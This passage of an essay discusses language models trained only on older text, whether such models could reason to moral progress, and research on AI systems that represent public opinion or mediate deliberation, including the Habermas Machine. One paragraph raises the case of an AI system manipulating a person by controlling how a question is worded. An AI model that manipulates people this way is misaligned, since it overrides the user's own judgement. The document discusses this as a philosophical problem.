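Several groups have since trained larger models of this kind, often called "vintage" models. Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the idea to classical Chinese.

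Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult, because old books often come with new introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues used a program to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases. Their model could still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their texts, but their model, TypewriterLM, could still give information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this leak to a periodical that started before 1913 and continued for decades. Their software had dated the whole periodical by its first issue.

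Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking models about historical events. On a lenient marking scheme, the leakiest version of TypewriterLM gave correct answers for 0.6% of the events after its cut-off. This low figure is less reassuring given that the same version gave correct answers for only 20.3% of the events before the cut-off. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values may have leaked in, which is harder to detect than a leaked event.

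Modern values can also enter during post-training. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had a Claude model rate talkie's answers, which they acknowledge made talkie's behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each of TypewriterLM's example answers to common words such as "the" and words from the historical passage on which it was based. But a modern model helped to select the examples, and it could have favoured answers that seem decent to us.

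Researchers have measured very little of how these models answer questions about slavery, votes for women or empire. The published tests of talkie and TypewriterLM mostly cover historical events, general ability and following instructions. *On what data is it trained?*, an online discussion of Ranke-4B, quotes the suggestion by the model's makers that users could ask it about gender roles or empire, but the sample answer quoted is about threats to peace, such as tensions in the Balkans. Guessing the model's answers on those subjects from what people generally believed in 1913 would be a mistake.

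Slavery would also be a poor test for these models. The United States abolished it in 1865, so text from before 1913 contains plenty of attacks on it. A proper test on slavery would need a much earlier cut-off, which leaves less text to learn from. Luo and colleagues also tested a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, and it answered no question about historical events fully correctly. Votes for women would suit the 1913 cut-off better because most countries still denied them then, although campaigners had already published a great deal.

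### Can a text learner only repeat its sources?

Some people would say that we don't need to wait for better experiments, because a model trained on text can only repeat its sources. Training rewards a model for predicting what the writers of those sources wrote. If nearly all of them treat slavery as normal, the most probable continuation does too, and training corrects any model that departs from it. If a few writers condemn slavery, the model may learn to condemn it, but then it is repeating those few. In either case, every standard it could use to judge the texts comes from the texts.

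The last step is true, but it doesn't follow that the model can only repeat what it has read. A mathematician who learned everything from textbooks can still prove a theorem that isn't in any of them. Similarly, a society's texts may contain principles that its own practices violate, even if few of its members have noticed.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery fourteen years earlier, relied on such principles in a speech on 5 July 1852. His audience in Rochester, New York, had gathered to celebrate the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal. Douglass praised its principles and the courage of the men who signed it. Then he asked whether he had to prove that a slave was a man. He said slaveholders had already admitted it. Virginia had 72 crimes for which a black man could be put to death, so its lawmakers evidently held slaves responsible for their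 actions. Douglass added that Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and that there were no such laws about animals.

Douglass took his premises from documents that slaveholders had written or claimed to honour. A reader of the Declaration and Virginia's criminal code could draw his conclusion even from an archive with no abolitionist pamphlets. A model that can apply Rawls to a world of triangles should be able to follow the argument, but finding it without help would be harder. Most people who read both documents never connected them, and Douglass had seen the contradiction in his own life as a slave. A model might need to be told to look for such conflicts.

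Noticing a contradiction also doesn't settle which side to give up. In 1848 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, a defender of slavery, argued that the Declaration was wrong to call all men equal. In 1857 Chief Justice Roger Taney kept the principle but claimed that the Declaration's authors had never meant it to include black people. A base model trained on all three men's words could continue a text by any of them.

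### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls described a way of dealing with such conflicts. We start with judgements about particular cases and general principles that seem to explain them. Where they clash, we revise whichever we find less convincing, then check how the change affects our other beliefs. We reach what Rawls called reflective equilibrium when our principles and judgements support one another, although a new case can always disturb it.

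Suppose a model trained on eighteenth-century American texts accepts that nobody should be taxed without representation and that women should not vote. Its training texts also describe widows who own land and pay tax on it. The model could conclude that these widows should have a vote, or it could avoid that conclusion by saying that men in the legislature represent the widows' interests. But British politicians had made the same argument about the colonists, claiming that Parliament represented them even though they could not elect its members. Accepting the argument for widows would undermine the case for American independence, which would be a much larger change to the model's views than giving widows the vote.

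The model could then produce an argument against making the vote depend on paying tax, since poor men and married women also have to obey the laws. More steps like this might lead it to votes for all adults, a position that few if any of the writers in its training data held, although each step started from something they believed.

The process can also go wrong. Calhoun made his views more consistent by rejecting equality, and a model could do the same. A conclusion that fits everything else someone believes may still be wrong if those other beliefs are wrong. So we need some way to tell whether a change in views is an improvement.

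Correcting factual errors is the easiest improvement to recognise. Defenders of slavery often claimed that slaves were content and could not look after themselves. People whose view depends on such claims should, by their own standards, give it up once they learn that the claims are false. Listening to the people affected helps for a similar reason, though a model can draw on their words only if those words survived. But someone like Calhoun might accept every fact and still deny that slaves' interests counted.

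### Extrapolated volition

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general answer called extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defines the right thing for us to do as what we would conclude we should do if we knew more, had considered more arguments and understood ourselves better. Suppose a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge, but you find only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade, because you think she would have asked for it if she had known what was there.

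Arbital gives the example of the Ancient Greeks. If they had told a superintelligent machine to promote their values, it might have spent the following centuries arranging glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to ask it what they would value if they knew more and had heard more arguments. A machine trained on a slave-owning society's texts could try to answer the same question about the people who wrote them.

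The theory also distinguishes improvements from some other changes. Under the theory, what is right depends on where knowledge and valid arguments would lead you from your present state of mind. A pill that made people think it is right to murder children would not make murder right, because it would change their minds without giving them either. For the same reason, successful propaganda for slavery would not make slavery right. ProgressGym's scoring would count either change as progress if it lasted into later centuries.

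But somebody has to decide which arguments are valid and which merely change people's minds. Arbital proposes using standards that we ourselves would endorse, so the result still depends on where we start. It accepts that a machine that cared only about making paperclips could learn every fact, hear every moral argument and go on making paperclips without having made a mistake. Slaveholders, by contrast, loved their own children and knew what it was to lose someone, so arguments about families separated at auction could appeal to those feelings. Even so, the theory does not guarantee that every slaveholder would have changed his mind.

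### Extending human philosophy to new questions

Finding out what we would conclude takes a lot of philosophical work. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will have to do some of this work themselves, because they will face questions that humans have not considered. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. His main example of how people do this is reflective equilibrium.

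His clearest case is manipulation. Suppose an AI system knows that a woman will say yes to a question worded one way and no to the same question worded another way. It can't easily find out by asking her whether it is manipulating her, because its wording would determine that answer too. No parent or advertiser has ever had so much influence over anybody, so our existing practices offer little guidance. If the system wants to avoid manipulating people, it will have to work out what manipulation means in a case like this.

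Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently advanced systems will eventually be able to reason about such questions as well as humans do. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to reason in ways that humans would endorse. This is close to the difference between grasping reasons and using one's own judgement. He suggests training them on examples of how people in practice extend a concept to a new case, and studying how their views change when they have a chance to reflect.

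It would be difficult to tell whether this had worked. Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. We would recognise a success, because physicists have since tested the theory. Carlsmith points out that we never get this kind of feedback in ethics. We can observe that people came to agree about slavery, but their agreement does not by itself show that they were right.

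Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, arguing that AI systems could make quick progress because philosophy does not require experiments on the physical world. Humans evidently know some things about philosophy, and a machine could plausibly copy whatever lets them know these things. This argument is stronger for logic than for ethics, where people disagree about whether there is anything to know.

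### How a realist and an anti-realist would judge the outcome

Suppose a model that had read nothing written after 1750 concluded that slavery was wrong. A moral realist would say that it had discovered a truth, since slavery was already wrong in 1750, whatever people thought. The realist would still want to know how the model reached that conclusion, because it might have been right by luck.

Anti-realists can also call the conclusion an improvement, but they mean different things by it. A constructivist would mean that the model had followed a sound procedure more carefully than the people who wrote its training texts. An expressivist would be expressing her own opposition to slavery, and she can oppose it even in societies where everyone approved of it. A relativist would find it hardest to say that the writers were mistaken, unless the writers' own standards, applied consistently, already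 condemned slavery.

Extrapolated volition is hard to classify. Arbital counts it as a form of realism, because there is a fact about what we would conclude, even if nobody has worked it out. Moore's open-question argument applies to it too, and Arbital gives the naturalists' reply that two things can be the same without this being obvious. Many realists would also object that the theory makes the truth about slavery depend on the minds of the people who ask.

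The disagreement matters most when a model reaches a conclusion that we reject. Suppose a future model, after long reflection on everything we have written, concludes that using pigs in medical experiments is wrong. If the model has a good record of moral reasoning, a realist should take this as some evidence that we are mistaken. Carlsmith doubts that this question has a single correct answer, and would ask whether the model had extended our concepts in a way we would endorse on reflection. If it had not, an anti-realist could reject its conclusion without finding any error in its facts or logic.

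## Whether there is one perfect society to understand

A model trained only on the texts of one century starts from that century's opinions. Current language models have learned from people of many centuries, classes and countries. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) thinks this variety could help them judge how a society shares out income and power. Everyone who judges a society has a sex, an income and a nationality, which may bias their judgement. A language model has none of these, but its training text describes people of almost every kind, so its judgements might approach what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere".

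Even if they did, all those viewpoints together might not point to a single best society. Several philosophers have argued that none exists.

### From no standpoint to every standpoint

Rawls tried to make people's choices impartial by imagining that they did not know their own place in society. Critics object that nobody can really forget who they are, and that anyone who could would also forget things worth knowing. A woman who cleans offices at night, for example, knows things about buses and childcare that few legislators do. Neuman reverses Rawls's approach by having the model draw on everyone's identity instead of excluding it.

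Rawls did not have to balance competing viewpoints, because people who know nothing about their own places in society all face the same choice with the same information. A model that includes every viewpoint has to give each one some weight. Neuman asks whether the weights should depend on population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and whether a hateful position should count at all. He concedes that no answer is neutral, so developers would have to make a value judgement before the model could make any. He also accepts that training text is not a fair sample of humanity, because affluent and educated people write and preserve more of it.

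A model's answer can also sound impartial for several reasons. Suppose its answer is that society A, where everyone earns 40, is more just than society B, where three equal groups earn 90, 60 and 30. Neuman describes four possible causes. The model might have reasoned as Rawls did and given priority to the least advantaged. It might have averaged the positions in its training text. It might be repeating the views of the lawyers, academics and journalists who wrote much of that text. Or post-training might have rewarded it for using the language of fairness and inclusion.

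Neuman proposes tests to tell these mechanisms apart. In some, a researcher tells the model that it is rich or poor, an employer or a worker. In others, the researcher tells it only that it does not know which position it will occupy. An impartial model should give much the same verdict whichever identity it is assigned. Another test describes an invented society of Orins, Belans and Taves, with each group's size, income, health and opportunities. The researcher then replaces the invented names with familiar ones, such as Christians and Muslims, and keeps the figures the same. If the verdict changes, the model is reacting to the names. A further test makes a historically dominant group the poorest and checks whether the model protects it or still sides with the group that usually gets sympathy.

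These tests would improve on Asghari and Biały's world of shapes because they change one detail at a time. Neuman also wants to run them on base and post-trained models to find out which stage of training produces the impartial language. He says in his abstract that the paper presents data from people and both kinds of model, but the first version, from October 2026, contains no results.

### Harsanyi's choice between A and B

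A model that passed every test for bias would still have to choose between societies A and B without knowing which group it would join. If it had an equal chance of joining each group, it could expect an average income of 60 in B, compared with a certain 40 in A. Harsanyi, who argued in the 1950s for the highest average welfare, would choose B if welfare rose in proportion to income. Rawls would choose A because the poorest group is better off there.

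Harsanyi's argument concerns welfare, though, and an extra 10 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose incomes of 30, 40, 60 and 90 bring 0, 70, 90 and 100 points of welfare. Average welfare is then about 63 in B and 70 in A, so Harsanyi would choose A too. But he would choose B if only one person in a hundred there earned 30 and everyone else earned 90, since the average would be 99. Rawls would still choose A, because that one person would be worse off than anyone in A.

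Harsanyi and Rawls are equally impartial. They disagree about whether people who don't know their place in society should assume that they have an equal chance of every place, and about whether large gains for some people can make up for a loss to somebody else. Neuman recognises that the first point matters, and he wants separate tests that do and don't give the model its chances of each place. But some of his other tests favour Rawls, such as those that require a model to protect basic liberties instead of trading them against welfare. A model that followed Harsanyi consistently could fail these tests even if it ignored every irrelevant label.

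### Whose opinions the models express

Researchers can already test whether models' answers represent everyone's opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probability each model gave each answer with the share of people who had chosen it, both in the general public and in 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

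Post-training made the models' opinions match Americans' opinions less closely. On a scale where 1 means identical opinions, an early base model called ada scored 0.81 with very conservative Americans and 0.79 with very liberal ones. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 and 0.71, so it was further from both groups, but closer to the liberals than to the conservatives. It also gave President Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. All nine models represented the opinions of widowed people, Mormons and people over 65 poorly, and telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped only a little.

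Those models are long out of date, but *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in newer ones. It compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 poll. In one task, the models answered many times as individual members of the public, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, the models estimated what share of the public would give each answer. For the largest pair, about 27% of the base model's simulated answers would have had to change to match the real poll, compared with 43% for the post-trained model. The post-trained model did better in the estimation task, with an error of 19% compared with 22% for the base model.

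A model can contain knowledge of many viewpoints, like the polling clerk's knowledge of how the citizens of B rank the three societies, or it can produce those viewpoints in something like their real variety. Post-training generally improved the models' knowledge but made them worse at producing the real variety. The post-trained models also made the groups about twice as different from one another as they really are, whereas the base models made them too similar. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model always plays the same helpful assistant, who then imitates a conservative or a Protestant. They also mention a simpler explanation, that post-training makes a model's answers less varied.

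Recent commercial models have similar problems. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had GPT-6-sol play 640 invented Koreans and answer eight policy questions from national surveys. The simulated answers differed from those of the matching real groups by 29 percentage points on average. On one question about work and family, nearly all the simulated citizens chose the same position, which only 61% of real respondents favoured. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group supporting a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times. None of the other five models got the direction right in most comparisons either.

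Models may also be moving away from ordinary opinion as they improve. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six developers to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared the results with existing ratings from a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they were harsher about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and acts that people find degrading. The gap was largest for loyalty, in scenes such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller ones.

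Kirgis stresses that the samples were small and that the study cannot show which stage of training caused the differences. A model that differs from the average American is also not necessarily wrong, since the average American of 1850 was wrong about a great deal. Neuman could add that combining viewpoints is different from averaging them. But a view from everywhere should presumably take loyalty and authority seriously, because many people do. The results fit Neuman's less flattering explanations at least as well. Those are that models repeat the outlook of educated professionals or have learned what their developers like.

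### The Utopian illusion

Neuman suggests that models playing different people could debate a policy before another model judges it. Oswald (2025) goes further in *Artificial Utopia* and proposes testing "utopian" institutions in computer simulations, partly with language models. His two main examples are citizens' assemblies and firms run by their workers. A simulated failure would hurt nobody, but the results would only be useful if the simulated people behaved like real ones.

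In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the societies language models simulate often differ from real ones. They had eight models invent characters and simulate conversations between them, then compared these with chats between real people. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workers but between 26.6% and 62.2% of the invented characters, depending on the model. Farm workers, fishers, cleaners and labourers make up about 40% of the world's workers but at most 6.4% of the characters. Part of the reason may be that these jobs account for only 1.7% of the occupations mentioned in a large collection of books.

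The characters also disagreed less than real people, repeated one another more and stayed longer on whatever subject came up first. In a separate experiment with one small model, the researchers varied the group size from 2 to 32 and found that the conversation became more cheerful as the group grew beyond five. Bian and colleagues call this the "Utopian illusion" and suspect that post-training contributes to it, because people who rate models' answers tend to prefer positive ones.

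The comparison was not entirely fair, because the human chats came from paid strangers making conversation and the simulated characters had nothing to compete for or decide. Models trained to reason at length were less cheerful, and one was about as positive as the people in one of the two collections of human chats, so better training might reduce the illusion.

Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated citizens, three on each side of a question, debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the citizens changed sides. This apparent open-mindedness mostly did not depend on hearing one another, since in five of the six models the groups ended up with almost the same majorities when each citizen could see only its own earlier contributions.

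This would be a serious fault in a machine that advised on good societies. C also has no open disagreement, because its soldiers break up the queues of people who want to vote. A system that associated a good society with polite agreement might identify few problems in C.

### Berlin on values that conflict

Isaiah Berlin, a British historian of ideas, thought that the search for a perfect society rested on a mistake. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he traced back to Plato the assumption that every real question has one true answer, that people can discover it, and that all the true answers fit together. A perfect society would then put all of them into practice. Berlin denied that the answers fit together. He argued that liberty and equality are both genuine values, but that complete liberty would let the strong destroy the weak. Justice can also conflict with mercy. He concluded that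 the idea of a society containing every good thing is incoherent, so people could not create one however clever or well-meaning they became.

Even in the reformed C, where everyone votes and earns 100, the government would have to choose, as with the popular singer in A, between keeping incomes equal and leaving people free to spend their money as they like. Berlin thought that either choice could involve a real loss, and that we have no common unit for measuring the loss against the gain.

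Berlin insisted this was not relativism. He thought human values were limited in number, and that people with enough imagination could understand a distant culture's values and see how somebody could live by them. A historian of absolute monarchy does this when she explains a courtier's idea of honour. If Berlin was right, a machine that understood several ideals of society, and what people would have to give up for each, would not lack any understanding because it failed to identify the perfect one.

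The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the example of the wolves. He argued that a law against murder takes away no liberty worth having, since liberty properly understood never included a right to kill. If we define our values well enough, they might turn out not to conflict. His argument is convincing about murder but less so about the singer, because people who buy concert tickets seem to be exercising a liberty worth having. Dworkin would answer that this depends on whether they had a fair share of money to begin with.

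### Sen and Gaus on whether we need an ideal

The Indian economist Amartya Sen thought that we could improve societies without knowing what a perfect one would look like. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he pointed out that believing the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world does not help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. We also can't just choose whichever option is closest to the ideal, because someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. A model that recommended an average of everybody's ideals could make the same mistake.

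Sen also doubted that impartial people would always agree on one answer. He imagined three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each child has a good claim that doesn't depend on favouritism. An impartial judge, human or machine, might understand all three claims and still not know who should get the flute. But the judge could easily say that smashing it would be worse than giving it to any of them. Similarly, all six people who disagreed about A, B and C could accept that C would be better with elections.

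Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher, replied in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that comparisons like these can fail to lead us to the most just society. He pictured possible societies as a landscape where higher ground is more just. If the landscape has a single smooth peak, Sen is right, because anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top. But if it has many peaks, someone who only walks uphill may get stuck on a low one.

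Suppose C scores 50 for justice and could reach 60 by letting citizens elect local councils. A national election would then bring it down to 40, because the generals still control the police and would use them against the winners. If civilians took control of the police as well, C would score 90. Someone who accepted only changes that raised the score would stop at 60. To see why C should go through the drop to 40, they would have to know about the better society that could follow.

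Gaus thought that an ideal could therefore be useful, but he doubted that we could know enough to rely on one. We have fairly good evidence about societies similar to our own and much less about very different ones. Someone who pursues a distant ideal may have to give up a fairly certain improvement now for an uncertain one later, which is the tyranny in his title. The generals' victims would certainly suffer, but the score of 90 is a guess. If small changes in institutions also have large and unpredictable effects, even a society very similar to the ideal might be terrible.

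A language model has the same difficulty. Its training data includes a great deal of writing about societies that have existed, and many utopian novels, but nobody has records from a perfect society. A more capable model might predict the effects of reforms better than people can, but its predictions would still be least reliable about the most unfamiliar societies.

Gaus thought that people with different values would explore different kinds of society and might discover things that others had missed, but they would also disagree about which societies were better. He concluded that we should look for rules under which people with different ideals could live together, instead of expecting them to agree on one ideal.

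### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick had proposed something similar in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He listed many very different people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. He thought no one kind of life could be best for all of them, and inferred that no single community could be ideal for everyone.

Nozick then imagined that anyone could create a world and invite others into it, and that anyone who disliked a world could leave and create another. A world would last only if nobody in it could imagine a better one that would also last. The nearest thing in real life is a framework in which people can found communities, persuade others to join, and leave when they want to. Nozick described utopia as this framework for utopias. Some communities might share all their property or ban alcohol, so people could give up many liberties by joining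 one, but nobody could force an ideal on people who had not chosen it.

Nozick distinguished two ways of looking for a good society. With a design device, people work out a description of the best society and then build it. With a filter device, they try many arrangements and discard those that fail. Nozick thought people were too complicated for design alone to succeed. A language model that described the perfect society from its training text would be a design device. A model could play a more modest part in Nozick's framework by suggesting new communities or helping people find one that suited them.

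But the framework still requires the sort of value judgements that people hoped it would let them avoid. People can leave only if they have the money, know what the alternatives are and can find a community that will take them. Nozick himself worried about children, who don't choose where they grow up. The child in the basement in Omelas could never use a right to leave. An egalitarian could also object that rich people would form rich communities and shut everyone else out. To answer these objections, someone has to decide which freedoms the framework should protect and who should pay for them.

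### The Habermas Machine

If people with different ideals have to share a society, a machine might help them find terms they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, built a system for this purpose and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought citizens should settle political questions by giving one another reasons.

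Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member wrote. The system then counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members see the top statements, rank them and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to produce new statements.

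Which societies are proposed matters as much as how votes are counted. If the six people who disagree about A, B and C voted on each pair, every vote would tie three to three. But a system that could also propose C with free elections would have an option all six could accept.

Over 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in the research. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to human-written ones 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They also rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided after using the machine, but groups that only exchanged opinions did not. The researchers found similar results with a sample chosen to resemble the UK population.

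In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minorities more than their share of influence. The team had tested groups of up to five people and warns that much larger groups might get short, bland statements. They suggest that 1,000 residents could start at 100 tables of ten, after which the machine would look for agreement among the tables.

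Larger groups would also take up more of people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Jang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their simulated citizens were poor stand-ins for real ones. Neuman, who wants models only to advise, also objects in principle. He calls such representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", and argues that a government cannot consult people by asking a model what they would say.

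Other critics question the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built for this purpose may conflict with Habermas's own theory, since Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. The machine also does not inform participants; *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If they all believe something false, it may help them agree on a policy based on that mistake.

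Tessler and colleagues accept much of this, writing in the 2026 paper that their original design prioritized combining opinions fairly over assessing their substance. The simulated election contributed most to the system's success, and it depends on predicting what each person will approve of. In the 2024 experiments, a fairly small, older model trained for that task predicted people's rankings better than a large general-purpose model did. This predictive ability is a descriptive grasp of people's values, much like the polling clerk's. The system may also need some grasp of reasons to draft a good compromise, because it has to find which of one person's reasons another could accept. But the process doesn't require it to judge whether the compromise is good.

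People can also agree on something terrible. The adults who stay in Omelas could probably approve a statement expressing deep sorrow about the child and regret that nothing can be done. A constructivist would reply that agreement makes a judgement correct only if everyone affected can take part on fair terms, and the child had no part in this one. On this view, a machine that helped run a fair procedure could help people reach correct judgements without making any of its own. A realist would treat even a fair agreement as evidence at most, and would give very little weight to one that excluded the child, who had the strongest objection.
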